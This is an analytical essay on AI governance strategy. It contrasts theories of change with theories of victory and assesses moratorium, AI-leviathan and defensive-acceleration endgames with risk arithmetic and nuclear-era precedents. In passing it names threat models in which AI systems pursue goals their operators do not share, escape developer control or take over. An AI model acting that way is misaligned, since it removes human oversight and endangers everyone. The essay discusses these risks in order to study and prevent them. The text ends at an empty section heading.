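# Theories of victory and theories of change in AI governance strategy

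## What the two terms mean and where they come from

AI governance is the body of policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy artificial intelligence. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, uses the term in this descriptive sense and also in a normative one, the aspiration that these arrangements promote good decisions. Governments supply only part of AI governance, since some norms and institutions come from the rest of society. The official part is still large. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, and found that the bodies had much the same priorities.

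People can agree on priorities without settling what those priorities are meant to achieve. This question is most pressing for people who work on transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. They have to choose between research, lobbying, technical standards and treaties, usually with little evidence about which will help.

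Two ideas recur in explanations of AI governance strategy. A *theory of change* is a causal account of how particular activities should lead to particular results. A *theory of victory* describes an end state that would count as success and a plausible route to it. Unlike a theory of victory, a theory of change can stop well short of any final goal. In 2024 Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that AI governance needs theories of victory. Both terms are older than that essay and come from outside AI.

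### Theory of change: from programme evaluation

In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding community initiatives that tackled health, schooling, housing and jobs in poor neighbourhoods all at once, and standard evaluation methods were poorly suited to them. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Carol Weiss (1995) proposed that evaluators start from the "theories of change" underlying a programme. She argued that every social programme rests on some theory of how and why it will work, whether or not anyone has written it down. She wanted evaluators to set out that theory in as much detail as possible, then collect data on each step to find where the theory fails.

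Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The basic theory is that trainees who learn work habits and a trade will find work. Weiss splits this into fifteen small steps. Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up and keep attending; trainers must teach well; jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby; employers must hire the trainees; and the trainees must stay. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all fifteen would succeed about one time in five. Consistent with this, Weiss reports that the best schemes raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and that part of the gain from a celebrated San Diego programme had faded after five years.

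Writing the chain down also shows what its designers have ruled out. The training scheme is based on the assumption that young people lack skills, when the real obstacle might be a shortage of jobs. Writing it down also reveals when colleagues are unknowingly working from different theories. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. At the extreme, their efforts cancel out. Connell and Kubisch's 1998 definition, quoted in the Global Family Research Project's *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex Multi-Site Initiative*, added that an evaluator should trace context as well as activities and outcomes.

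Whoever writes the chain chooses where it ends. Weiss's ends at a steady job with good earnings. Weiss mentions the hope that steady jobs will prevent crime and drug use only as an aside, without laying out steps that lead there, and the method does not require them.

### Theory of victory: from military strategy

The military term has a longer and more disputed history. In 1979 the strategist Colin Gray complained that the United States had no theory of victory for nuclear war. Gray argued that the country had no grounds for choosing one way of using nuclear weapons over another without an idea of how such a war might end on acceptable terms and what the balance of power would be afterwards. Many readers found the idea of winning a nuclear war repellent, and the phrase has caused some discomfort ever since.

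Brad Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, revived the idea for possible regional wars with Russia or China. Roberts, a former Pentagon official who directs a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, begins with a dictionary-style definition of a theory of victory as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. A comparison with strategy gives a sharper definition. War colleges teach strategy as the alignment of ends, ways and means, but a planner can align all three without explaining why the chosen actions would produce the desired outcome. The theory of victory is that explanation, and Roberts wants planners to write it down so that wargames and outside critics can test it.

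In *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, the short version of his argument published in War on the Rocks, Roberts attributes to America's adversaries Russia, China and North Korea a theory of victory that consists of two propositions. The first is that if they seize something quickly, they can exploit divisions among America's allies to prevent a decisive military response. The second is that the United States will concede before it risks a long contest of escalation, because it has less at stake in the region. In this theory, the war would end with Washington giving up the interest it was defending and with its security guarantee looking unreliable.

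Roberts and Weiss ask for nearly the same thing, a causal story explicit enough to test, but the word "victory" also commits the planner to an outcome that settles the matter. In *Theory of Victory* (2008), J. Boone Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, treats victory in war as a judgement about the political situation afterwards. People can therefore disagree about whether it has happened, and can later change their minds. Bartholomees recounts an American colonel telling a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be true but was also irrelevant.

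Bartholomees uses two scales to describe the gap. Achievement measures how well a side carried out its strategy. Decisiveness measures how far the result resolved the underlying political issues, from full resolution through no change to making them worse. A side can carry out its strategy well and still leave those issues almost unchanged.

Some defence writers prefer the term "theory of success". Frank Hoffman, whom Roberts quotes, prefers it for national strategy, which seldom aims at defeating an adversary. Roberts keeps "victory" because the problem at hand involves an adversary that has defined the contest as zero-sum. By that reasoning, "theory of success" would suit AI governance better than "theory of victory", the term it took from defence writing, because the field has no single enemy whose surrender would end the danger.

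### One rule, two end states

Suppose a government requires AI developers to report every large training run, the long computation that produces a model. "Large" needs a number. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary by the scholar Matthijs Maas, records a definition of "frontier" models that draws the line at, for example, 10^26 arithmetic operations. A theory of change for the rule might run like this:

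1. The threshold catches the runs that could produce dangerous models.
2. Developers measure their computing use and report it honestly and early.
3. A public agency employs people who can interpret the reports.
4. The agency spots a worrying run while there is still time to act.
5. It has the legal power to intervene, and uses it.
6. The developer complies, and fewer dangerous models reach the world.

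Any link can fail, and the first has a poor record elsewhere. In the 1990s, American export controls defined "high-performance computers" by a fixed speed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade while the controls grew steadily less effective. An evaluator following Weiss could also check each of the other links, for instance by counting late reports or timing the agency's responses.

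If every link holds, the government learns of large runs early and can step in. That still leaves open whether the rule is a step toward permanently halting development of the most capable AI or a way to make continued development safer.

Working backward, also called backchaining, shows why. The planner starts from the end state and asks what must come just before it, then what must come before that, until the chain reaches the present. Just before the permanent halt, inspectors must be able to confirm that nobody is training above the limit. Before that, they must know who has enough computing power to try, so governments must already have begun collecting that information. In safer continued development, the last step is that developers release powerful models only after tests that reliably reveal danger. A regulator must therefore be able to test each such model, which requires knowing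 which ones are coming, so this chain also leads back to the reporting rule.

They part company over how to design it and what to do with the reports:

| Design choice | If the aim is a permanent halt | If the aim is safer continued development |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold over time | Falls as developers learn to do more with less computing | Rises as regulators gain confidence in models of a given size |
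| Response to a report above the line | Stop the run | Test the model, require fixes, let work continue |
| Who needs the information | An international body, since one country cannot enforce a worldwide halt | A national regulator may be enough to begin with |
| Sign of success | Reports stop because the runs have stopped | Reports keep coming and the models pass their tests |

Two officials could therefore support the same bill, agree on all six links, and still disagree when the first alarming report arrived. In Bartholomees's terms, the rule could get the highest rating for achievement but still rate "status quo" for decisiveness. Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis note that an intervention may support several theories of victory, only one, or some at the expense of others. Because two end states can share an early step, people may also be able to do useful work before they agree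 on where it leads.

### How writers on AI used the term

The vocabulary was unsettled well before 2024. *What is your theory of victory*, a 2022 post by a self-described newcomer to the concept on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likened a theory of victory to a theory of change because both call for concrete actions and benefit from working backward. It said the two differ mainly in probability, since a theory of victory describes what happened in the best few per cent of possible futures, perhaps the top 5 per cent or the top 1.

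Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the term for any outcome that counts as success, whether in the top 5 per cent or the top 20. His theory of victory for climate change would include likelier outcomes than his theory for AI, because he thought success with AI less likely. The author revised the definition in response.

Muehlhauser's usage is better because a percentile cannot define victory. If people have an even chance of solving a problem, the best 5 per cent of futures contain only a tenth of the successes. If the chance is 1 per cent, four in five of the best 5 per cent are failures. Somebody has to say what would count as victory. The post describes this as easy enough for climate change and farm animals, but much harder for AI, where people disagreed even about whether a given action helps or harms.

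Also in 2022, Matthijs Maas made the theory of victory one part of a "strategic perspective", a cluster of views that tend to go together. The cluster includes assumptions about the technology and how governable it is, a loose theory of victory or "impact story", historical analogies to guide thinking, and intermediate goals with near-term actions to reach them. Maas wanted to map these clusters so that researchers could see which assumptions drove their disagreements, and left open whether everyone in the field needed to share one. Several perspectives might coexist, provided that the people acting on them did not wreck each other's work. The later review for the Institute for Law & AI uses almost the same definition for "strategic approach", and lists it with other terms under the heading of theories of change.

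In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy to 229 people it believed knew about AI governance, and 107 responded. The survey asked for each respondent's theory of victory, which it defined as the main high-level plan they would propose for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. It also asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", what other goals they would add, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

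In the survey, an intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI accidents" and less specific than a single intervention. The organisers gave examples from global health and development: making better or cheaper malaria vaccines, or raising literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. In the reporting example, "give governments early knowledge of large training runs" would be an intermediate goal, and the bill with its threshold would be an intervention. Asking at this level let the organisers collect views on priorities from people with quite different end states in mind.

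Rethink Priorities left the survey's findings out of its public announcement. At first, readers had to request access to a folder. Later, anyone with the link could open it, though a policy still governed what they could share. The survey closed before ChatGPT was released, and one of its authors has since warned that later readers may find odd omissions in the list of goals.

Katzke and Bullock's essay gave "theory of victory" its most structured form in AI governance. In their account, a theory of victory consists of an "endgame" and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a state of existential security, in which the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future. Strategy is therefore one part of a theory of victory, whereas Roberts had used the term for the logic inside a strategy.

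In a later study, Convergence Analysis moved the boundary again. It kept "theory of victory" for end states and the broad routes to them, and used "strategy" for what the AI governance community should do now and in the coming years. Under this division, a strategy can succeed and make the world safer without bringing about existential security. Others have dropped the word "theory". *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses "strategic visions" for high-level views about how to get through the transition to powerful AI. BlueDot Impact's course unit *Visions of Victory* teaches that report with Katzke and Bullock's essay as optional reading.

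A writer who asks for a "theory of victory" may therefore want an end state, a plan, or the reasoning that connects them. The two terms were not originally rivals. In its 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis criticizes the habit of defining AI governance by the disasters it should prevent, not the use of theories of change. A theory of victory needs a theory of change to explain how its end state could be reached. The disagreement is over whether people working on AI governance should settle the end state before they choose what to do.

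## The case for stating the end state first

In their 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock argue that AI governance should aim at existential security. They anticipate the objection that risk management is a continual process in which no risk ever becomes negligible. That approach may work for ordinary risks such as road deaths, which a country can survive every year. But nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, even a low one, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

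Existential security is a modest goal in one respect. It describes a world safe enough for people to decide for themselves what they want from AI, rather than a flourishing society.

### One target or many dangers

Writers on AI risk have said much more about threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, than about end states. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, another Convergence Analysis post that Katzke wrote earlier in 2024, sorts threat models into four kinds: people deliberately using AI to do harm, competition pushing companies or states into building dangerous systems, complex systems failing by accident, and AI systems pursuing goals that their operators do not share. A planner who starts from this list needs an answer to every item on it. Katzke and Bullock think it is generally easier to work out how to bring about one outcome than how to avoid several.

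Their analogy comes from chess, where beginners often fall into opening traps. Learning to avoid each trap separately is hard, and many find it easier to learn an opening system such as the London, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's moves.

Chess players trust the London system because people have tried it in many games. Nobody has tried an endgame for AI, so a planner who proposes one must still check it against all four kinds of danger. But a single target does help with design, because the planner can check one arrangement against four dangers instead of building four defences and hoping they fit together.

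Katzke and Bullock warn that a strategy against one danger can accidentally undermine a strategy against another, and that people may be pursuing incompatible end states without having said so. They give no example, but two of the risks that Delaney and colleagues single out illustrate the problem. One is a takeover by misaligned AI, and the other is a small group of people using AI to concentrate power. Restricting the most capable models to a few closely supervised developers might make a takeover less likely but also give those developers the power that other people want no one to have.

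Katzke and Bullock therefore ask everyone in the field to make their theories of victory explicit and, "when appropriate", public. Publication does not suit every plan. A government that announced that it planned to build transformative AI first and then forbid it to everyone else would give its rivals a reason to race. Publishing a less aggressive plan lets people check it later. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reviews a plan for "victory" as its author understood it in mid-2024. The plan was to buy time through agreed red lines and voluntary commitments by AI companies, then use powerful AI for useful intellectual tasks. Because the steps were written down, the author could check which of the reasons for hope in 2024 still held.

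### What a theory of victory has to satisfy

Katzke and Bullock require an endgame to be existentially secure and to preserve optionality, which is humanity's continued ability to choose among different futures. A safe but mediocre world that nobody could change would fail the second requirement, because the first stable arrangement people reach is unlikely to be the best one available. They would also like an endgame to allow a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its long-term relationship with AI.

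The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop work at once. It must also prescribe action, so hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will permanently halt AI progress doesn't qualify.

Finally, the theory must pass these tests in every plausible scenario, because planners can't tell which one will happen. Katzke's post on scenario planning cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts argued about existential risks for months. They had incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

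The number of possible futures grows quickly as variables are added. Three possible arrival dates for advanced AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which Katzke reviews, used variables that combine into 486 scenarios, so they examined the variables one at a time. Doing so can mislead. For example, someone might prefer a late arrival to an early one and an easy safety problem to a hard one, yet still prefer an early arrival if safety turned out to be easy, since the benefits would come sooner. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with more than 15 million combinations, then used expert forecasts and a computational method to reduce the combinations to four representative scenarios.

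Katzke and Bullock therefore expect a robust theory of victory to recommend different endgames and strategies for different scenarios. This weakens the chess argument. A beginner learns one opening system to avoid preparing a separate reply to everything the opponent might play, but a theory with a different endgame for each scenario again gives strategists several targets to plan for. They must also recognise which scenario they are in, so they still need some forecasting.

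As long as no theory of victory is clearly best, they prefer interventions that support several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening the organisations that work on governance. If few such interventions exist, they would "go all in" on one theory or a few compatible ones. If two theories reduced AI risk equally, they might choose the one that brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner, because AI could help reduce nuclear, biological and climate risks.

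Their preference for work that serves several ends is usable today, and the reporting rule for large training runs would satisfy it. But applying it requires first listing the candidate end states, and the choice of list can change the verdict. Public awareness, for example, might lead people impressed by AI's power to want their own country to develop powerful AI first, even though awareness looks helpful on almost any list.

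### How low the risk has to stay

The security test needs a numerical threshold. Katzke and Bullock's example is an "expected time to failure" of "several hundreds or thousands of years", meaning the average wait before a catastrophe. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 1 per cent a year, the average wait is 100 years and the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 63 per cent, the figure Katzke gives in the scenario-planning post.

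By the same formula, their threshold permits considerable danger. An expected time to failure of 300 years means a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. At 1,000 years the chance is still 9.5 per cent, and at 5,000 years it is 2 per cent. Few people would call the first two figures negligible. The threshold fits better with the other half of their definition, which requires only that risk stay low for long enough to plan the future. The tolerable level of risk then depends on how long the planning takes, which they do not specify.

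Katzke's earlier post contained a stricter condition, "sustainability". Ideally, a theory of victory should keep reducing the yearly risk, not just hold it at a low level, so that the cumulative risk might approach a limit. Katzke conceded that a sustainable plan may be harder to carry out. If so, people might pursue an easier one first to buy time.

A LessWrong commenter accepted that a risk of 1 per cent a year was intolerable but doubted that risk had to keep declining. The commenter thought a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough that the expected time before a catastrophe was many millions of years, and that almost all the difficulty lay in reaching an acceptable level. Katzke agreed that such a low constant risk would be sustainable, but questioned whether reaching an acceptable level was the main difficulty. Katzke's example was nuclear risk, which may have been acceptable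 after the Soviet Union fell, provided that it kept falling, but which did not keep falling.

Working through some cases shows how far each of them is right:

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| Constant, expected wait of 300 years | 28% | 96% | Certain |
| Constant, expected wait of 1,000 years | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
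| Constant, expected wait of 10 million years | 0.001% | 0.01% | Certain |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 5% of itself each year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls slowly: 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102 and so on | 50% | 91% | Certain |

Humanity has a chance of never failing only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years. When each yearly risk is small, that chance is roughly e^(−total). A risk that starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent of itself each year adds up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which gives about an 82 per cent chance of never failing, with nearly all the danger in the first century. If the risk shrinks by only 1 per cent of itself each year, the total is 1 and the chance drops to 37 per cent. In the table's last case, the risk keeps falling for ever but the total still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. A continuing decline is therefore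 not enough unless it is fast. The commenter's ten-million-year case is secure for any period people could plan for, though not for ever.

Katzke and Bullock are right that a risk that stays above a fixed level is unsustainable, but a risk that is far from negligible today may still be compatible with lasting security if people keep cutting it quickly. Someone who believes that every improvement helps can accept this arithmetic, but then has to explain what would keep the risk falling by 5 per cent a year rather than 1.

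### What the nuclear case offers

Katzke and Bullock cite a precedent from the 1940s, when scientists and public figures proposed end states for nuclear weapons. One was international control, which had little chance while the war lasted. The physicist Otto Frisch recalled that people worked on the bomb because German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Niels Bohr tried to prevent an arms race through an understanding with the Soviet Union. He won President Roosevelt's interest, but the attempt failed after a bad meeting with Churchill, to whom Roosevelt deferred. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and arsenals large enough to threaten humanity's survival came later. Katzke and Bullock think that strong international coordination could have averted the existential risk even then. Einstein called for a world government, and at one point so did Edward Teller,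 the "father of the hydrogen bomb".

Bertrand Russell wanted much the same end state, a single international authority that alone could make atomic bombs and would guard the world's uranium with its own forces. To achieve this, he suggested in *The Bomb and Civilization*, written shortly after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among close allies willing to share military secrets. He thought that if this took a war or two, the wars would be short and America would win them.

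Einstein considered this option, which he called preventive war, and rejected it. He noted that no military leader had suggested the Soviet Union would surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia. He argued that victory would leave Western Europe in a worse state than defeated Germany, and that the victors would spend generations policing Soviet territory. He and Russell both wanted a central authority but disagreed about strategy. In Katzke and Bullock's terms, Russell's plan prescribed action clearly enough but was implausible.

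Some of this carries over to AI. Nuclear weapons and transformative AI both promise a decisive advantage to whoever has them first, which encourages racing. The differences pull in several directions:

- Nuclear weapons threaten humanity only if somebody uses them. An advanced AI system might escape its developer's control, so it may be in nobody's interest to build one.
- A bomb has one purpose. AI has countless peaceful uses, which makes the case against developing it harder to win, but it can also strengthen defences, where a bomb can only deter.
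- Building either takes great resources. Anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it, however, so AI could spread much faster.

The possible loss of control affects Russell's route most. The United States might race for superintelligence on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because racing would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

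The nuclear case shows that people can describe an end state early, but it gives little reason to think that describing one helps to bring it about. Russell, Einstein and Teller all stated theirs plainly, and the world arrived at mutually assured destruction instead. Katzke and Bullock do not count this as existential security because it relies on nuclear powers behaving rationally, though they note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon destructively since 1945. That record cannot settle whether the arrangement is secure, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of eighty years without one.

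Jeff Caruso, who writes about cyber warfare, objected on the EA Forum that the whole approach was unsuited to AI, because theories of victory come from studying what has failed in past wars and AI has no such history. He also asked how the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly when Soviet spies had penetrated Los Alamos, and added that in software the attacker always has the advantage. One of the essay's authors replied that espionage had sped up the Soviet programme but that the Soviets still needed several more years to build a bomb. Russell had proposed using those years for coercion, which did not depend on keeping secrets. Caruso answered that nobody can contain such an important technology without accounting for espionage, and that AI raises the same issue. The author then suggested that whoever developed transformative AI first might use it to block everyone else's spying,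 but did not endorse the plan.

The author's replies defend the monopoly example but don't answer the complaint about precedent. Military strategy offers a better answer, because Colin Gray demanded a theory of victory for nuclear war although nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. A theory is therefore possible without precedent, but the plausibility test then has to rely on analogy and argument. Caruso has the stronger position on espionage, because the author's suggestion assumes that the leader already has transformative AI. The leader's secrets are most exposed before then, when its defences are still no better than its rivals' attacks. But tighter secrecy may make AI systems more opaque and so more dangerous, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out.

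### Working backward without choosing an end state

Part of the argument had support from outside Convergence Analysis some months before the essay. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023), by a LessWrong writer who does not work in the field, lists projects such as making AI companies legally liable for the damage their products cause. When a reader asked about broader strategic work, including which intermediate goals to pursue, johnswentworth replied that it could be valuable but that a survey was the wrong tool, a criticism that applies to the survey Rethink Priorities had run. johnswentworth recommended that researchers work backward from an end goal such as "don't die to AI", look for the main barriers, have others attack their ideas, and gather information widely about the available options. This would help them discover goals and obstacles that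 nobody had thought of, while a survey is better at showing people what their colleagues already believe.

johnswentworth applied the method to forecasts of China's computing power, which the reader had also mentioned. These forecasts would matter if governments controlled AI by controlling access to computing, because they would show how much Chinese cooperation governments needed. But a legal approach would probably need China's agreement whatever the forecasts were, so johnswentworth saw little reason to study them.

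This supports working backward more than it supports settling the end state. "Don't die to AI" names an outcome to avoid, which is the negative framing that Katzke and Bullock want to replace, and it is compatible with every endgame they consider. In the original post, johnswentworth also played down the choice between broad targets such as licensing and a moratorium, arguing that draft legislation that would do what its supporters wanted was scarcer. The post advised people to spend most of their time on drafting and to change the target if they ran into barriers.

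## The end states that have been proposed

In its 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis examines three endgames without choosing between them. A moratorium would stop everyone from building AI above a certain capability. An "AI leviathan" would be a powerful AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building a rival. "Defensive acceleration" would keep protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. The first two resemble the 1940s proposals for, respectively, international control of nuclear weapons and an American monopoly on them.

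### A moratorium

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants humanity to close the "Gates" to superhuman general-purpose AI. Aguirre argues that such systems may be only a few years away, that they could disempower or kill everyone, and that weaker systems can supply nearly all the benefits people want from AI. If some benefits do require superhuman systems, people can build those systems later, once they judge them safe, but they probably could not reverse a decision to build them. In *Keep The Future Human*, a later essay, Aguirre suggests reinforcing the Gates by writing programs and proving mathematically that they have chosen properties, such as that a human can shut them down. At the time, engineers could do this only for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre expected AI proof software to extend the method much further.

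Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed stricter terms in an essay for *Time*. He called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms became more efficient, and they would have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

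Katzke and Bullock think a moratorium would guarantee security from AI for as long as it held, and would keep humanity's options open because people could lift it. They doubt that states could establish it and enforce it indefinitely. The precedents they cite are mixed. Since the Cold War, states have mostly kept nuclear weapons from spreading, except to North Korea, but have made less progress on disarmament. Even the successes may not carry over to AI, because no single bomb threatened humanity's survival, and the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned opinion against using nuclear weapons again. Climate change built up slowly enough for experts to agree and for engineers to develop renewable energy.

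Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work out what enforcement would involve. They are researchers at MIRI, and their draft has the United States and China leading a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
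- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would track new chips and hunt for existing ones using power consumption, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and intelligence.
- Researchers must stop work that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The upper limit is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the definition of "frontier" models quoted earlier. Some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

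The ban on research responds to the problem that better algorithms let people do more with the same machine. A reader of Katzke and Bullock's essay argued on LessWrong that a permanent moratorium would therefore eventually have to cover home computers and phones as well as data centres. Another reader replied that this was true only if algorithms kept improving, and that enforcement might stop that improvement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to produce it. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, but consider monitoring them wrong even if it were possible.

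They think a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the ban would have to stop rare breakthroughs as well as steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at once. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that nobody has made such a breakthrough than to count chips.

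This difficulty is less serious if the moratorium is temporary. The reader who raised it thought that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions when conditions allowed, perhaps after alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) had a record of several years' success and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. Their moratorium could still count as an endgame by Katzke and Bullock's standard, which requires security only for long enough to plan the future, but it leaves open which arrangement should follow.

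The more immediate obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A halt would need both countries. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding restrictions as political will grows.

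Governments took small steps along that route in 2026. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Tech Policy Press) reports that China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States relied on executive power without a treaty. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has proposed such a dialogue, drawing on the two countries' experience with military talks about incidents at sea.

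Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

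The talks make a moratorium somewhat more plausible than it was in mid-2025, because the two governments it depends on now discuss the subject at the highest level. But the announcements are at most the first stage of MIRI's route. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training or offered to let the other inspect its chips.

### An AI leviathan

A leviathan would remove the need for that kind of trust. Whoever had transformative AI would use it to stop everyone else from developing it. The first developer might do this alone, by force or by what Katzke and Bullock call "superintelligent diplomacy". Alternatively, several powers might create a leviathan together.

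Nick Bostrom describes the joint version in *Superintelligence*. Rival states that wanted to enforce treaties on their vital interests would need an agency so powerful that it amounted to a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world. Bostrom thinks the agency's creators might build it well because they might already be superintelligent. But if those creators are AI systems, somebody must first have solved the problem of controlling them.

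Samuel Hammond, whose series *AI and Leviathan* also explores the idea, sees a global power that restores order through mass surveillance as one of two dangers to liberal democracy. The other is the collapse of states. He argues for a "bounded" leviathan that humanity could still control. Katzke and Bullock point out that those limits might weaken enforcement, and that malicious or unwise people could exploit whatever controls remained. Without such controls, a mistake in building the leviathan might be permanent. Katzke and Bullock also leave open who should build it, when it should receive its powers, and how it would represent humanity's interests.

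They do offer a rule for rejecting the option. A leviathan is not worth it if the chance that the first transformative AI pursues problematic goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without one. If the first chance is 40 per cent and the second is 30 per cent, the rule tells planners to reject the leviathan, although it would be under control 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the moratorium would succeed. The rule can also err in the other direction. If the chances are 55 and 70 per cent, planners may keep the leviathan, although it would be under control only 45 per cent of the time.

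The trouble is that the rule compares one option's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. A better comparison puts success against success, and needs two more quantities. Even a controlled leviathan might lock in a bad future, and a failed moratorium might not end in disaster. Write *p* for the chance that the first system is misaligned, *L* for the chance that a controlled leviathan locks in a bad future, *q* for the chance that the moratorium succeeds, and *s* for the chance that things go well even if it fails. The chances of a good outcome are then:

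- Leviathan: (1 − *p*)(1 − *L*)
- Moratorium: *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

With *p* at 40 per cent, *q* at 30 per cent and no risk of lock-in, the moratorium is the better choice only if *s* is above 43 per cent. If the risk of lock-in is 25 per cent, *s* only has to be above 21 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, the two options tie even if every failed moratorium ends in disaster. Rejecting the leviathan may therefore be right in the original example, but for reasons the rule leaves out.

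Nobody knows whether *s* is high or low. Years of delay might give researchers time to make AI safer, but Scher and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which leaders suspect a covert project and consider leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The value of *p* isn't fixed either, because a country racing to build a leviathan has less time to make it safe.

### Defensive acceleration

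Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term "defensive acceleration" in 2023. It builds on differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe and others took up in 2022. The idea concerns the order in which technologies arrive. If a vaccine platform comes before an easy method of making new viruses, the two inventions do less harm than in the opposite order. Governments can influence the order by funding defensive research, rewarding companies that do it, and delaying or banning some offensive technologies.

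In one proposed end state, AI permanently strengthens defence faster than attack. Katzke and Bullock consider this existentially secure. It keeps options open because no technology stays off-limits forever, and it doesn't require a single authority over the world.

Katzke and Bullock question whether defensive acceleration can reach this end state, because private companies lead AI development and profit gives them little reason to put defensive technologies first. Planners also cannot always tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. If defence needs time to catch up, countries may have to slow offensive AI together, which poses the same coordination problem as a moratorium. Katzke and Bullock suggest that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory of victory than alone.

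Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour attackers. Others may favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, AI systems may learn to break into critical computer networks before anyone has secured them all. Defences usually have to cover a whole society, even though a single group with a working tool is enough for an attack. Defenders must also succeed every time. With an independent 95 per cent chance of containing each of twenty new threats, they would contain all twenty only about 36 per cent of the time.

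This argument is strong if a single failure would be catastrophic and weaker if societies can recover from most failures and learn from them. It supports combining defence with controls on the few technologies that are hardest to defend against, but it does not justify neglecting defence elsewhere.

### A balance between several powers

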